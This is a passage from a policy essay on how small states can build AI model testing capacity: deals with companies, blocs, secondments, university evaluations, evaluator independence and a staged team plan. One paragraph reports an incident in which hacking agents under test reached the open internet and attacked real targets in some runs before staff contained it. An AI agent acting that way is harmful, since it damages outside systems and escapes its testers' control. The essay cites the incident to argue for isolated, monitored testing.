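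Grimm opposes rules that would make governments buy European models, arguing that Mistral's Medium 3.5 performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs fourteen times as much. Grimm calculates that even if three large governments together spent $3 billion a year on models, this would equal only 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue. A country of five million would therefore probably not persuade Anthropic to accept a testing clause by threatening to take its business elsewhere, though it might well persuade the local firm that installs the model in its hospitals.

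Leicht proposes that a country quickly build data centres, which are scarcer than money for AI companies, and let American companies use them in return for a promise that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in that country. The promise wouldn't cover unreleased models, which are the ones UK AISI wants to test. It also wouldn't have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone, including Americans, because the promise applies only to models on sale in the United States.

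Most small states have no essential AI chip supplies to withhold, but those that do have a stronger position. Leicht thinks states building a joint model would have to threaten to hold back supplies such as Dutch chip-making machines to stop Washington from blocking the project. But Brookings warns that treating these supplies as leverage would invite the confrontation such states want to avoid.

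Allied countries could also host copies of American models. Grimm outlines a plan for American companies to install their models on isolated computers in these countries, perhaps a couple of weeks after release. The precedent is Trident, the nuclear missile system that Britain controls and the United States helps to maintain. A later restriction might stop updates without switching off the installed copies. But the US government would first have to allow the export, and the companies would have to trust another country to guard their most valuable files.

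### Deal with the companies, or form a bloc?

Leicht and Grimm think smaller states should start with the AI companies. Leicht argues that a treaty with the United States can collapse over an unrelated quarrel, whereas a company that relies on a country's data centres has a reason to lobby on that country's behalf. Grimm sees AI security institutes as the natural go-betweens, since their staff already deal with the companies and understand the models.

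Chatham House prefers coordination to building AI infrastructure, which it doubts does much for cyber defence. It argues that countries can together appeal to interests they share with the companies, such as keeping customers' trust and preventing disruption across whole systems. It also proposes using the testing network in emergencies to share warnings and support cross-border response teams. The network was not designed for political action, so members would have to agree to this new role.

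Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several places. A small state could combine these, for example by buying AI from several places and sharing sovereignty over testing with other countries.

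The events of 2026 are a reason not to rely on companies alone, because Anthropic obeyed the export order in June and appears to have complied with what was only a request in September. Lobbying may shorten an interruption, as Britain's reportedly did, but Latvia and Slovenia have less influence in Washington than Britain does.

Blocs have their own problems. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, only in late June 2026, after France initially opposed it. Brookings also cites a draft letter from the US State Department that would bar members from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter is undated, and Washington may never have sent it. A shared testing institute would probably provoke less opposition than a rival model, because it wouldn't compete with any American product.

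On balance, a state of five million people has more reason than Germany to join a bloc, because it has little to offer an AI company on its own. Before the bloc forms, it can sign whatever agreement a company offers, for a short term and with the same wording its neighbours use, so that they can renegotiate together later.

### Borrowed people

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes exchange staff. A small state could pay an engineer to spend a year at UK AISI, which can employ foreigners, and then come home. This would cost little more than a salary, and the engineer would learn what published guidance leaves out, such as how to tell a broken test from a weak model. The engineer might not come back, and one who did could not share the companies' secrets. Grimm thinks that good pay, a clear mission and quick hiring matter most for attracting experts, and a ministry that takes six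 months to offer a returning engineer a job will probably lose them.

Universities and other research groups can start evaluating AI before their state has a safety institute. Australia took part in the February 2025 exercise with technical help from its national research agency, nine months before it announced an AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, and several needed little hardware. One South African team tested language models on its universities' machines and some rented computing, without outside funding. A Ugandan group, Sunbird AI, used about 20 hours of graphics processor time for a speech recognition study.

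All twelve projects would be hard to sustain because they depended on grants, free credits or other support that runs out. The South African team also relied on volunteers to label its data. Somebody has to repeat the tests when the next model appears, so a government that works with a university should pay for at least one permanent post there.

Private evaluators already have expertise that states could use, but the field is small and its members know one another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to someone who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR says that it takes no money from frontier laboratories and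 that the board appointment came after the investigation ended.

Such ties don't prove bias, and an evaluator with no links to the companies may also have little experience of their models. A small state can ask evaluators to list their ties from the past year, as the EU does. It can also pay the evaluator directly, which avoids the worst problem of audits that developers pay for. It should insist on keeping the test code and logs, or it will have to pay for the same work again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's accreditation service to certify evaluators for sensitive work. Other countries could then hire the evaluators it certifies.

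### If the United States restricts access again

| Route | What would probably survive | What could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and shared methods | The software, published tests and tests of open-weight models | American contributions |
| Joint testing body | Work on open-weight models, languages and incidents | Early access to American models |
| Jointly built model | The finished model | American chips for the next one |
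| Voluntary agreement | Results already shared | New models |
| Legal right to test | The power to demand answers and impose fines | Access, if the company obeys Washington or leaves the market |
| Public contract | Logs already delivered, and perhaps compensation | The service itself |
| Data-centre deal | The buildings, and a company with a reason to lobby | The models |
| Secondments and universities | Skills, staff and tests in the national language | Placements in American institutions |
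| Private evaluators | Contracts with firms outside the United States | An American firm's freedom to share results |

Some evidence supports the first row. The nine other members completed the July 2025 exercise without the United States. American aims in the network may also differ from those of its partners. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Any member might advocate for its own interests, but only the United States can cut off access to most of the leading models.

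Every state would still have open-weight models, which are only months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Many of the best are Chinese, so they only partly solve dependence. The Chinese government or the companies could stop the release of new ones, but nobody can withdraw copies that states have already downloaded.

### From nothing to a working team

In the first year, a state could hire just the report reader, the network specialist and the engineer. At the top of the British pay scale, their salaries would come to about £435,000. If the state matched UK AISI's total spending per employee, the team would cost up to £2 million.

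| First-year step | Evidence for it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use Inspect to repeat a published test on an open-weight model until the scores agree | The 2024 exercise, where matching the settings closed most of the gap | Yes, by larger institutes |
| Check harmful requests in the national language with a university, using at least two human reviewers | The 2025 exercises, where AI judges missed many harmful answers | Yes |
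| Write testing, logs and notice of new versions into public contracts | Access stops easily when it rests on goodwill | No, not for this purpose |
| Send one person to a larger institute | The need for skills that guidance doesn't teach | Not by a state this small, as far as is known |

The French institute's advice gives a state a good way to decide whether to continue. If the team's findings have not led anyone to change a contract, repair a system or refuse a licence, the state should find out why before it hires seven more people.

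By the third year, a team of about ten could fully test open-weight models on rented chips. It would need a secure place to test them, as UK AISI's lapse in July 2026 shows. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and attacked real targets in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A team of three with no security staff might not have noticed, so a new team should keep hacking agents off the internet and postpone such tests until someone can monitor the traffic.

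In its third year, the team could also ask to lead part of a joint exercise. Singapore has shown that a small country can do this, though it is rich and helped found the network. At about the same stage, the state could join a shared testing body and negotiate common contract terms with its neighbours. Both are untested outside the EU, so the state should keep its first three people at home even if it joins the shared body.

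Larger partners should continue to test unreleased models, because developers are unlikely to give dozens of small teams early access. They should also handle difficult simulated networks such as Zero Energy. Biological weapons testing needs scarce specialists and very secure storage, and a small team could create a danger by doing it badly. A smaller state can still send its partners questions, such as whether a model's filters catch a request in Latvian for a pathogen.
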